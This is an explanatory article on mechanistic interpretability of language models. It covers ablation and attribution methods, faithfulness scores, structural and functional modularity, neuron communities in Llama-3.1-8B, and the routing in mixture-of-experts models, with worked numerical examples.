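# Modularity and sparsity in large neural networks, and the limits of mechanistic interpretability

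## What does it mean to decode a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them until the network does its task well. In a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the task is to predict the next piece of a text, and there are billions of weights. Someone with access to the weights can look up every one and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

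Elhage and colleagues (2021) wrote that mechanistic interpretability aims to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Their motive was safety, since a readable account of a model might explain its harmful behaviours and perhaps allow researchers to anticipate those of future models. Decoding a network in this sense means identifying its working parts, explaining what each contributes, and correctly predicting how changing one would affect the output.

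### From a token to a prediction

The transformer is the standard design for language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a series of additions to a running vector, and most methods in the field depend on that description.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table of embeddings. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Every layer then adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the token's residual stream.

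A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, and each head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then adds a weighted mix of those tokens' vectors, after a linear transformation, to the current stream. This is how the vector at "is" can come to hold something about France. The other block, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), works on each token's vector separately. For the token at position *n*, one layer computes

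$$x_n' = x_n + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_h(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad x_n'' = x_n' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_n').$$

The formula leaves out a rescaling step, normalisation, that comes before each block. Llama 3 8B has 32 such layers. After the last one, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model samples a token from these, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

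Since each block only adds to the vector it receives, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and one contribution from each head and each MLP. With the last normalisation held fixed, every logit can be split up in the same way. This sum does not by itself explain the output, because the terms are not independent: each block's input contains the output of all earlier blocks.

### The MLP layer and its neurons

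The MLPs hold most of a model's weights, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Prox*, so much of the work of decoding falls on them. Early transformers used a simple MLP: a matrix, a non-linear function, a second matrix. Most current open models use a variant with an extra matrix, SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. The layer computes

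$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the gate acts as a soft switch on the corresponding "up" value.

The same equation is easier to understand one hidden unit at a time, which is how Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, prefer to write it. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the *i*-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and $d_i$ the *i*-th column of the down matrix. Then

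$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,d_i, \qquad a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. The number $a_i$ is its activation, which changes from token to token, while the vector $d_i$ stays fixed after training. A neuron's only effect is therefore to add its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

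Suppose the gate value $g_i\cdot x$ is 2 and the up value $u_i\cdot x$ is 1. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76, and a neuron with output vector (0.5, −1) adds (0.88, −1.76) to the stream. If the up value were −1, the activation would be −1.76 and the neuron would add the opposite vector. Such reversals matter in real models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations promote the token "John" in two unrelated settings: a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A researcher who collected only the texts with the neuron's highest activations would miss this behavior.

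Ferrando and colleagues give the usual reason for studying individual neurons rather than describing the hidden vector in some other set of coordinates. In a purely linear network, one can rotate the hidden vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no set of axes is special. A non-linear function that acts on each entry separately removes this freedom. This makes neurons the natural place to look for meaning, though there is no guarantee of finding it there.

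### Switching a part off

The most direct test of a neuron is ablation, which means replacing its activation with another value and running the rest of the model to see what changes. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon", with logits 3, 1 and 0 after the prompt about France. One neuron in the last layer has activation 2, and the dot product of its output vector with the unembedding column for "Paris" is 0.5. The neuron therefore adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the logit of "Paris", and it adds nothing to the other two. Setting its activation to zero lowers the logit of "Paris" from 3 to 2 and its probability from 84% to 67%.

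Zero is only one possible replacement. If the neuron's average activation over ordinary text is 1.5, replacing its activation with that mean lowers the logit only to 2.75. If its activation is −1 on "The capital of Italy is", substituting that value lowers the logit to 1.5. Researchers call this last method activation patching. All three results are correct, but they differ because each compares the neuron's activation with a different alternative. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. They also describe self-repair, in which later components make up for the missing one, so a neuron may contribute to the output even if removing it has little effect.

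Large effects can also mislead, because removing any sizeable part of a network does damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares each ablation with a control that removes a random set of components of the same size and mix of types. It attributes to the chosen components only the accuracy lost beyond the loss in the control.

### Two yardsticks: loss and KL divergence

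A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so an experimenter needs one number for how much an ablation changed the prediction, usually the rise in loss. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and experimenters average it over a large body of text. In the toy case, if "Paris" came next, zeroing the neuron raises the loss on that token from 0.17 to 0.41.

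Had the text continued with "Rome", the same ablation would have *lowered* the loss, from 2.17 to 1.41, because the damaged model bet less on "Paris". Gains and losses of this sort can cancel in an average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the problem by comparing the two probability distributions directly, whatever the text went on to say:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k},$$

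where *P* comes from the intact model and *Q* from the altered one. It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. Here it comes to about 0.08. That is exactly the average change in loss one would see if the next tokens followed the intact model's own probabilities.

Much of the recent argument over neurons relies on measurements of loss. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one open model raises its loss by 2.9%, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses that 2.9% as a fixed limit for comparing 23 models. It isn't obvious that 2.9% is small. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) points out that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model's last improvements took far more training compute than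 its first. A small percentage increase can therefore mean that the model no longer has whatever it learned last, which may well be the part that researchers most want to understand.

### Estimating the effect instead

Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for every neuron. Attribution replaces all those runs with an estimate. Write *M* for the output of interest, say the logit of "Paris", as a function of a neuron's activation *a*, and let δ be the change one has in mind. The true effect and the estimate are

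$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\delta.$$

For zero-ablation, δ is −*a*, so the estimate is the activation times the gradient, with the sign reversed. For patching, δ is the difference between the neuron's activations on two prompts. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every neuron at once. *AtP* (2024) reports that estimating the effects of all neurons takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

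In the toy example, the gradient is 0.5 and the activation is 2, so the estimated drop is 1. This is exact because the logit depends linearly on the neuron's activation. If the neuron were in an earlier layer, later layers might damp its effect, so that it contributed 0.75*a* − 0.125*a*² to the logit. At *a* = 2 the contribution would still be 1, and ablation would still remove 1. But the gradient at that point would be only 0.25, so attribution would predict a drop of 0.5, half the actual drop.

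Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that this is the main source of error in practice. The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the neuron, which in their tests was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the neuron itself and almost uncorrelated with it. They correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series, ½δ²*M*″(*a*), which supplies the missing 0.5 in the example and makes the estimate exact. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five steps cut the error by up to 82%. An older method averages the gradient along the path between the two activations. It also gives the right answer in the example, where the average gradient between 2 and 0 is 0.5.

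The errors are also uneven. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, four components account for 80% of the total error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). Most researchers screen every component with the fast estimate and then check a short list by exact intervention, which makes sense when the errors are this concentrated. Li and Subramani found a more worrying problem when they ran two respectable attribution methods on the same models and tasks. Of all the neurons that either method picked out for a task, only about 16% were picked out by both.

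### Features, circuits and faithfulness

To explain what a neuron is for, and not only that it matters, researchers talk about features. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition, but a feature usually means a property of the input that a person could recognise and that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this is the name of a city". Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, published in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, starts from the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A feature may line up with a single neuron or be spread over many, and a model may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons, which are coordinates of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses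 about which variables the model uses. Researchers therefore have to argue for the features they propose.

A circuit is a set of units, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. The units may be attention heads, whole MLPs, neurons, or features that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. The two standard tests are to remove the circuit, which should ruin the behaviour if the circuit is necessary, and to remove everything else, which should preserve the behaviour if the circuit is sufficient.

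The second test gives rise to a score that the literature calls faithfulness. Let *m* measure the behaviour, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit alone})-m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{everything ablated})}.$$

If the difference is 2 for the full model, 1.6 for the circuit alone and 0 with everything off, the score is 0.8. The score can exceed 1, so it shouldn't be read as a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of misleading sentence, with scores of 0.20 and 3.48. The second circuit has a larger effect than the full model because the ablation also removed components that counteracted it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score for the same circuit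 also changes with the ablation method.

A more basic problem with the faithfulness score is that it compares only outputs, while faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the model performs. A circuit could reach the right answer through a different computation from the full model's. *From Approximation to Emergence* holds that a circuit claim should come with advance predictions of what happens when one removes a node, sets it to a baseline, or inserts its value from another run. Passing many such tests justifies some trust in an explanation, at least on the kind of input that the tests covered.

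### The problem of scale

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 14,336 neurons in each MLP of the 8B model, so its 32 layers have 458,752 in total. The largest version, with 405 billion weights, has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, or 6,709,248 in total. Switching off each of its neurons separately would take 6.7 million runs of the model for a single prompt. These runs wouldn't show how neurons act together, and even the 8B model has about 105 billion pairs of neurons.

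The structure of the network matters so much because of numbers like these. If the 8B model were divided into a thousand equal modules that barely affected one another, an explanation could take one module at a time, and the number of pairs to consider would drop by a factor of a thousand, to about 105 million. If instead only 1% of the neurons mattered on any one input, there would be about 4,600 neurons and 10 million pairs to consider for that input, which is still a lot of work, but work one can imagine automating. The architecture doesn't guarantee either property. Every neuron in a layer takes its input from the whole residual stream and adds its output back to it, so in principle any neuron can affect every neuron in every later layer.

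## Do large networks divide into modules?

A network can be modular in structure or in function. In a structurally modular network, the units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Anyone who has the weights can check this without running the network. In a functionally modular network, different groups of units do different jobs, and checking this requires running the network on inputs to see which units matter for what. The thousandfold saving imagined above for Llama 3 8B depends on structural modules, because it assumes groups that barely affect one another, but most recent evidence from language models is about functional modules.

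### Cutting up the graph of weights

To look for structural modules, researchers treat the network as a graph, with a point for each neuron and a line for each connection. The thickness of a line is the absolute value of the weight. Suppose someone sorts the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score the result by its normalised cut:

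$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the lines from group $X_i$ to neurons outside it. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the weights of all the lines attached to each neuron in the group. A low score means the groups are well separated.

Take four neurons, A1 and A2 in one layer and B1 and B2 in the next. The weights are 0.9 between A1 and B1, 0.9 between A2 and B2, 0.1 between A1 and B2, and −0.1 between A2 and B1. Each neuron's lines then have a total weight of 1. If the groups are {A1, B1} and {A2, B2}, each has a volume of 2 and lines worth 0.2 leaving it, so the score is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. If all four weights were 0.5, the same grouping would score 1. Dividing the score by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection weight that leaves a group, which is 10% in the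 first case and 50% in the other. (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves the sum, so its scores need doubling before any comparison.)

A real network has too many possible groupings to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which approximates the best grouping from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. Any graph with uneven weights will have some clusters by chance, so they shuffled the weights within each layer many times and tested whether the trained network divided better than its shuffled copies.

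Trained networks usually divided into groups more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights, though by a small margin. Researchers trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and pruned them until 90% of the weights were zero. With ten groups, the average score was 7.14, against 7.40 for the shuffled copies, which means that about 71% of the connection weight left its group, compared with 74% after shuffling. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, lowered the share to 67%. Well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also scored better than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. The clusters were real, but studying one group of a digit network in isolation would have missed most of what went in and out.

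Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute separate things. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one version both digits were the same, and in the other the network had to add two different digits and give the last digit of the sum, a task suited to processing each half separately. The results support the idea only weakly, because networks trained to add were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies but had no better absolute scores.

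### Training a network to be modular

All of those networks were image classifiers. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, included language models and used a simpler measure, the share of squared weight that stays inside a group:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

The four-neuron example scores 1.62/1.64, or 0.99. A random division into *k* equal groups scores about 1/*k*. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, spectral clustering's best score with four groups was 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. An image classifier divided into two groups scored 0.6, compared with a chance level of 0.5. Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary training leaves the groups highly enmeshed.

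The Pythia result rules out modules only in the coordinates that training happened to produce. One side of each MLP matrix is the residual stream, and, normalisation aside, its axes are as arbitrary as those of the hidden vector in a purely linear network. Groups that look mixed in one set of coordinates might therefore be separate in another.

Because *C* is a smooth function of the weights, gradient descent can increase it directly. Golechha and colleagues fixed the groups in advance, more or less arbitrarily, and subtracted a multiple of *C* from the usual loss:

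$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}-\lambda C.$$

Two passes of fine-tuning with this clusterability loss raised Pythia's score for four groups from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, became completely clusterable and still solved the task, apparently using the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.

The separation made circuits smaller, at least in image classifiers. For each label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, an automated procedure removed every connection the network could do without. The remaining circuits had 61% more weights on average in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty acted on only a tiny share of the network's weights, so most of this difference must come from a reorganisation of the computation.

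The loss did not make groups specialise more than they did without it. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary network also specialised in particular labels. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a billion-weight version of Google's Gemma on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised with or without the loss, and the modular model performed worse. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman had similarly found that limiting the connections between the two halves of a small network did not generally make the halves specialise. Clear specialisation appeared only when very few connections remained.

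So separating a network's wiring does not necessarily separate the jobs it does. The evidence from large language models is much more favourable for functional modules, which do separate jobs even if their wiring is not separate.

### Do different tasks use different neurons?

Neuroscientists have found that the human brain uses largely distinct networks for language, for formal reasoning such as mathematics, for reasoning about other people and for reasoning about physical objects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models are organised the same way. They assembled 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. A physical task might be to judge whether a rubber duck floats, and a social one to judge how someone feels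 after losing a competition. They ran the tasks on six open models with between 24 and 123 billion weights.

Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues used attribution to estimate each neuron's effect on the choice between the two answers. They listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one.

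The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random lists of that length, drawn from two million neurons, would share about two. Even tasks as different as arithmetic and guessing emotions therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

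Attribution is only an estimate, so they checked it by intervention. They took the neurons listed for one task, ran the model on another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. (Averaging the separate figures for the six models gives a slightly smaller gap, with falls of 23.5 and 2.7 points.) The effect was most selective for language, where replacing the activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains.

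Formal reasoning contributes heavily to the average drop of 25.9 points. It has 20 of the 46 tasks, about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, and the largest drop, 32.0 points. The drops for physical and social reasoning are 16.0 and 7.9 points, so the average would be about 19 if each domain counted equally. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and some of these differ only in whether the numbers are written as digits or words, so we should expect considerable overlap among them. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain damage was not statistically significant.

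The lists might reflect vocabulary, since tasks about people use words about people. Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in several ways. The best measure, based on sentence embeddings, recovered the four domains with an index of 0.39, much worse than the neurons did. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after a regression controlled for prompt similarity.

They also ran the whole procedure on GPT-2, which is hundreds of times smaller. GPT-2 handled 77% of the language pairs correctly but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. This is below the chance level of 25% because the model tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Its overlap within domains was 2.67 times its overlap across them, compared with more than four times in the large models, and the ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks. The prompts and the method alone therefore do not create the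 full pattern. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, not just ability, so the control can't show that modules appear because a model has learned to reason. Earlier training checkpoints of the same large models would make a better comparison.

### How much rests on the top 0.1%?

A cut-off of 0.1% excludes 999 of every 1,000 neurons. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs, and the separation became much weaker as the lists grew. The table gives the overlap averaged over all six models and the accuracy loss for one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

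| Neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains (points) | Accuracy lost across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Longer lists will naturally overlap more, as the paper points out, but this explains only part of the change. Two random lists, each with 5% of the neurons, would overlap by 2.6%, far below the 10.2% for unrelated tasks. It seems that a small number of very influential neurons are specialised and that a much larger number of less influential ones serve many kinds of task. The larger group matters, because interfering with the top 5% for one domain lowers performance in the others by almost 17 points.

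The kind of intervention matters just as much. In Qwen2.5-32B, giving the listed neurons their values from the other prompt lowers formal reasoning by 32.9 points, but the drop is only 8.0 points when they take their average values and 6.2 when they are set to zero. For physical reasoning, the drops are 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points, in the same order. Values from the other prompt do more harm because they carry information about the wrong answer. Without the listed neurons' information, the model still answers most questions correctly. These neurons clearly influence the answer, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the place where the reasoning happens.

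The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. All 46 are short questions with one correct continuation, scored at the last token of the prompt, and each model was tested only on questions it could already answer. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks by the brain network they expected each to engage, but many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The set leaves out much of what language models do, such as recalling facts, translating or deciding whether to refuse a request. It also has no category for problems that need several kinds of reasoning at once. The paper gives the example of a detective novel, where a reader has to combine motives, physical clues and deduction. Nobody knows yet whether the four groups of neurons would remain distinct on such a text.

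### Finding groups without choosing the tasks

Researchers can avoid choosing tasks in advance by starting with the neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, and only then investigated what the groups do. They used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts.

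They analyzed neurons only at the last token of each prompt, using attribution to estimate how strongly each one influenced the model's preferred next token, in either direction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

The next step was to build a graph in which a line joins two neurons that appear together on these lists more often than chance predicts. Neurons that appear on many lists will often coincide by chance, so the strength of a line depends on how surprising the coincidence is. If two neurons each appear on the lists for 1,000 of the ten million prompts, they would appear together on an average of 0.1 prompts by chance. The method requires at least five joint appearances, which in this example is 50 times the number expected by chance.

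Shilov and colleagues then applied the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely linked groups in large graphs. A resolution setting controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. No single setting suits every behaviour, so they used six and pooled the results. They called the groups communities and kept those with at most 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

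Up to this point a community is only a statistical pattern. To find out whether it does anything, they tested it on another ten million prompts, using the KL divergence between the intact and the altered predictions. A community explains a prompt within a chosen set of layers if it passes three tests:

1. Setting the community's neurons to zero changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
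2. Setting all the *other* MLP neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-on ones, hardly changes it (at most 0.2).
3. Setting every MLP neuron in those layers to zero, again apart from the always-on ones, changes it substantially (at least 0.7).

The last test is included because some layers contribute almost nothing to some predictions, and in such a layer any group of neurons would look sufficient.

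### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model produce a word that starts with a vowel after the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the most likely next word is "crucial", at 33%.

Shilov and colleagues tested the six-neuron community on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they instead kept the six, along with four always-on neurons, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. So for this one prediction, the model needs almost nothing else that these six MLPs compute at that token. The attention heads and the MLPs in the other 26 layers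 were still running normally.

The six neurons largely duplicate one another. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on a sample of 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers still switched off. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six present, 0.68 with only the neuron in layer 14, and 0.06 with all six. Removing any single member, including the one in layer 14, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so someone who ablated these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

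The search found thousands of communities. One with nine neurons determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and another with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 contributes to addition. Most have simpler functions. When a language model sorted the communities found at one resolution, it put 42% under common phrases, such as "each other", nearly 20% under the suppression of particular words, and less than 4% under retrieval and computation.

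Some community passes all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. This standard is generous, since it can leave the other 31 layers unexplained. The figure is 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. The baseline to subtract is about 3%, the share of prompts still covered after the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled groups may cover these prompts because one influential neuron is sometimes enough.

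These percentages could be underestimates, because the method looks only at the last token and misses any mechanism that spreads over several positions. At each resolution, it also puts every neuron in exactly one group, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms. Still, nine in ten prompts lack even a one-layer explanation, and the communities found so far are far narrower than the domains of Han and colleagues. Their "language" or "formal reasoning" neurons might consist of many such communities, but nobody has checked.

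### Why the size of the unit matters

Two other studies of modules in language models seem to contradict each other. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) reported that a model's skills do not correspond to recognised cognitive functions. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported modules that correspond neatly to programming, mathematics and writing.

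The two studies use different definitions of a module. Bhandari and colleagues treat an entire weight matrix, with millions of weights, as a module. They took three models from the Llama 2 family, each with about 7 billion weights, and pruned them separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions to find out which matrices the models relied on for each set. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the skills that each question required. The researchers then linked skills to matrices through the question sets to build a network of skills. The groups in this network did not match categories such as memory or social cognition. They also fine-tuned only the matrices associated with a group of skills. Those matrices changed more than others did, but accuracy improved no more clearly than when they fine-tuned the same number of random matrices. Fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

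Yu and colleagues grouped individual neurons in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into matching groups at the same time. It chooses the groups so that each group of neurons is as active as possible on its own texts, and it favours groups of similar size. With 15 or 20 modules, their average activity predicted a text's category with about 82% accuracy, but K-means, a basic clustering method, reached about 80% on the largest model with 20 modules. More importantly, the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module and always returns the number of modules requested, so it assumes that modules exist. Yu and colleagues also judged the modules only by their activity and did not switch any off, although a neuron can be active on texts about mathematics without contributing to the answers.

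Han and colleagues' findings suggest how both results could arise. The important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language also has a substantial share in the early layers. Within the shared layers, the domains mostly depend on different neurons. An analysis of whole matrices would average over these neurons and show little specialisation. An analysis of single neurons could show a lot, though only an intervention can show whether it matters for the output. Together, the studies suggest that language models specialise at the level of neurons and small groups of neurons, and that the larger blocks of the architecture are a poor guide to this specialisation.

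### Why would modules arise at all?

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1960s that complex systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions within their parts are much stronger than those between them. Such a system can grow out of stable pieces, and a fault or an improvement in one piece does not disrupt the rest. Simon's argument explains why modularity is useful, but not how an automatic process would produce it.

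Research on simulated evolution suggests two ways that networks can become modular. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that networks evolved modules when the goal kept switching between tasks that shared the same subproblems. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that penalizing connections was enough to produce modules. Filan and colleagues give this second mechanism as their reason for pruning networks.

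Neither mechanism fits language models very well. Ordinary training doesn't directly penalise the number of connections, though researchers can add a penalty to get sparser, more readable weights. The goal doesn't alternate either, because training typically mixes all subjects from the start. Biologists have also proposed that specialisation saves energy in the brain by keeping most neurons quiet, but a language model uses no extra energy when a neuron is active.

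Han and colleagues therefore favour an explanation based on interference. A model often has to do several kinds of processing on the same text, and if these used the same neurons, their signals would get mixed up. Learning would also suffer, since an adjustment that improved arithmetic could damage grammar. Using separate neurons protects against both problems. Shilov and colleagues suggest that reserving neurons for one purpose uses up capacity, so it may be worthwhile mainly for common computations that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket. That would fit the kinds of community they found, but they acknowledge that common behaviours are also the easiest for their method to detect. Neither team tested its explanation. A mixture-of-experts model has separate networks within a layer by design, but each network doesn't necessarily have a job that a person could name.

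### Separate jobs on shared wiring

The interference explanation requires only that signals stay separate on the model's training texts, so functional groups can exist even in a densely connected network. Suppose neuron A, in an early layer, responds only to French, and neuron B, in a later layer, responds only to computer code. If the dot product of A's output vector with B's gate vector is 0.5, a graph of the weights would show a strong link between them, even though they respond to different kinds of text.

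On a French novel, A might have an activation of 2 and so add 1 to B's gate value (ignoring normalisation). If this raises the gate value from −6 to −5, B stays inactive, because SiLU maps both numbers to almost zero. On an ordinary program, A is inactive and adds nothing. An experimenter who tested the model only on such novels and programs would find two neurons with separate functions and miss the link between them.

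If the model instead reads a program with comments in French, A's activation is again 2, but B's gate would have been 1 without A, and A raises it to 2. With an up value of 1, B's activation rises from 0.73 to 1.76. The link between the two neurons was already there, but it took an input that activated both to reveal it. A boundary between functional modules therefore holds only for the kinds of input on which someone has tested it, whereas a boundary in the weights would hold for every input.

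## Are the experts in mixture-of-experts models readable modules?

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model build in some boundaries that hold for every input. Most of its layers replace one large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts add exactly zero, so an explanation of how the model processes that token can ignore them. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the top ten models with published architectures on Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking site, all use this design.

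These boundaries separate the experts only partly, because an expert that runs can still affect experts in later layers through the residual stream. Researchers also disagree about whether each expert has a function that a person could describe.

### How the router works

The router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector $x$ gives each expert $E_i$ a score $r_i$. The layer runs only the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

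$$r=W_r\,x,\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{r_j}},\qquad \mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i\in T}g_i\,E_i(x).$$

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k$ is 2, only the first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Some models instead apply the softmax to all the scores before choosing, and some have shared experts that run on every token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied open models including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them per token. Each expert has 768 neurons, so 6,144 of a layer's 98,304 neurons run on a given token.

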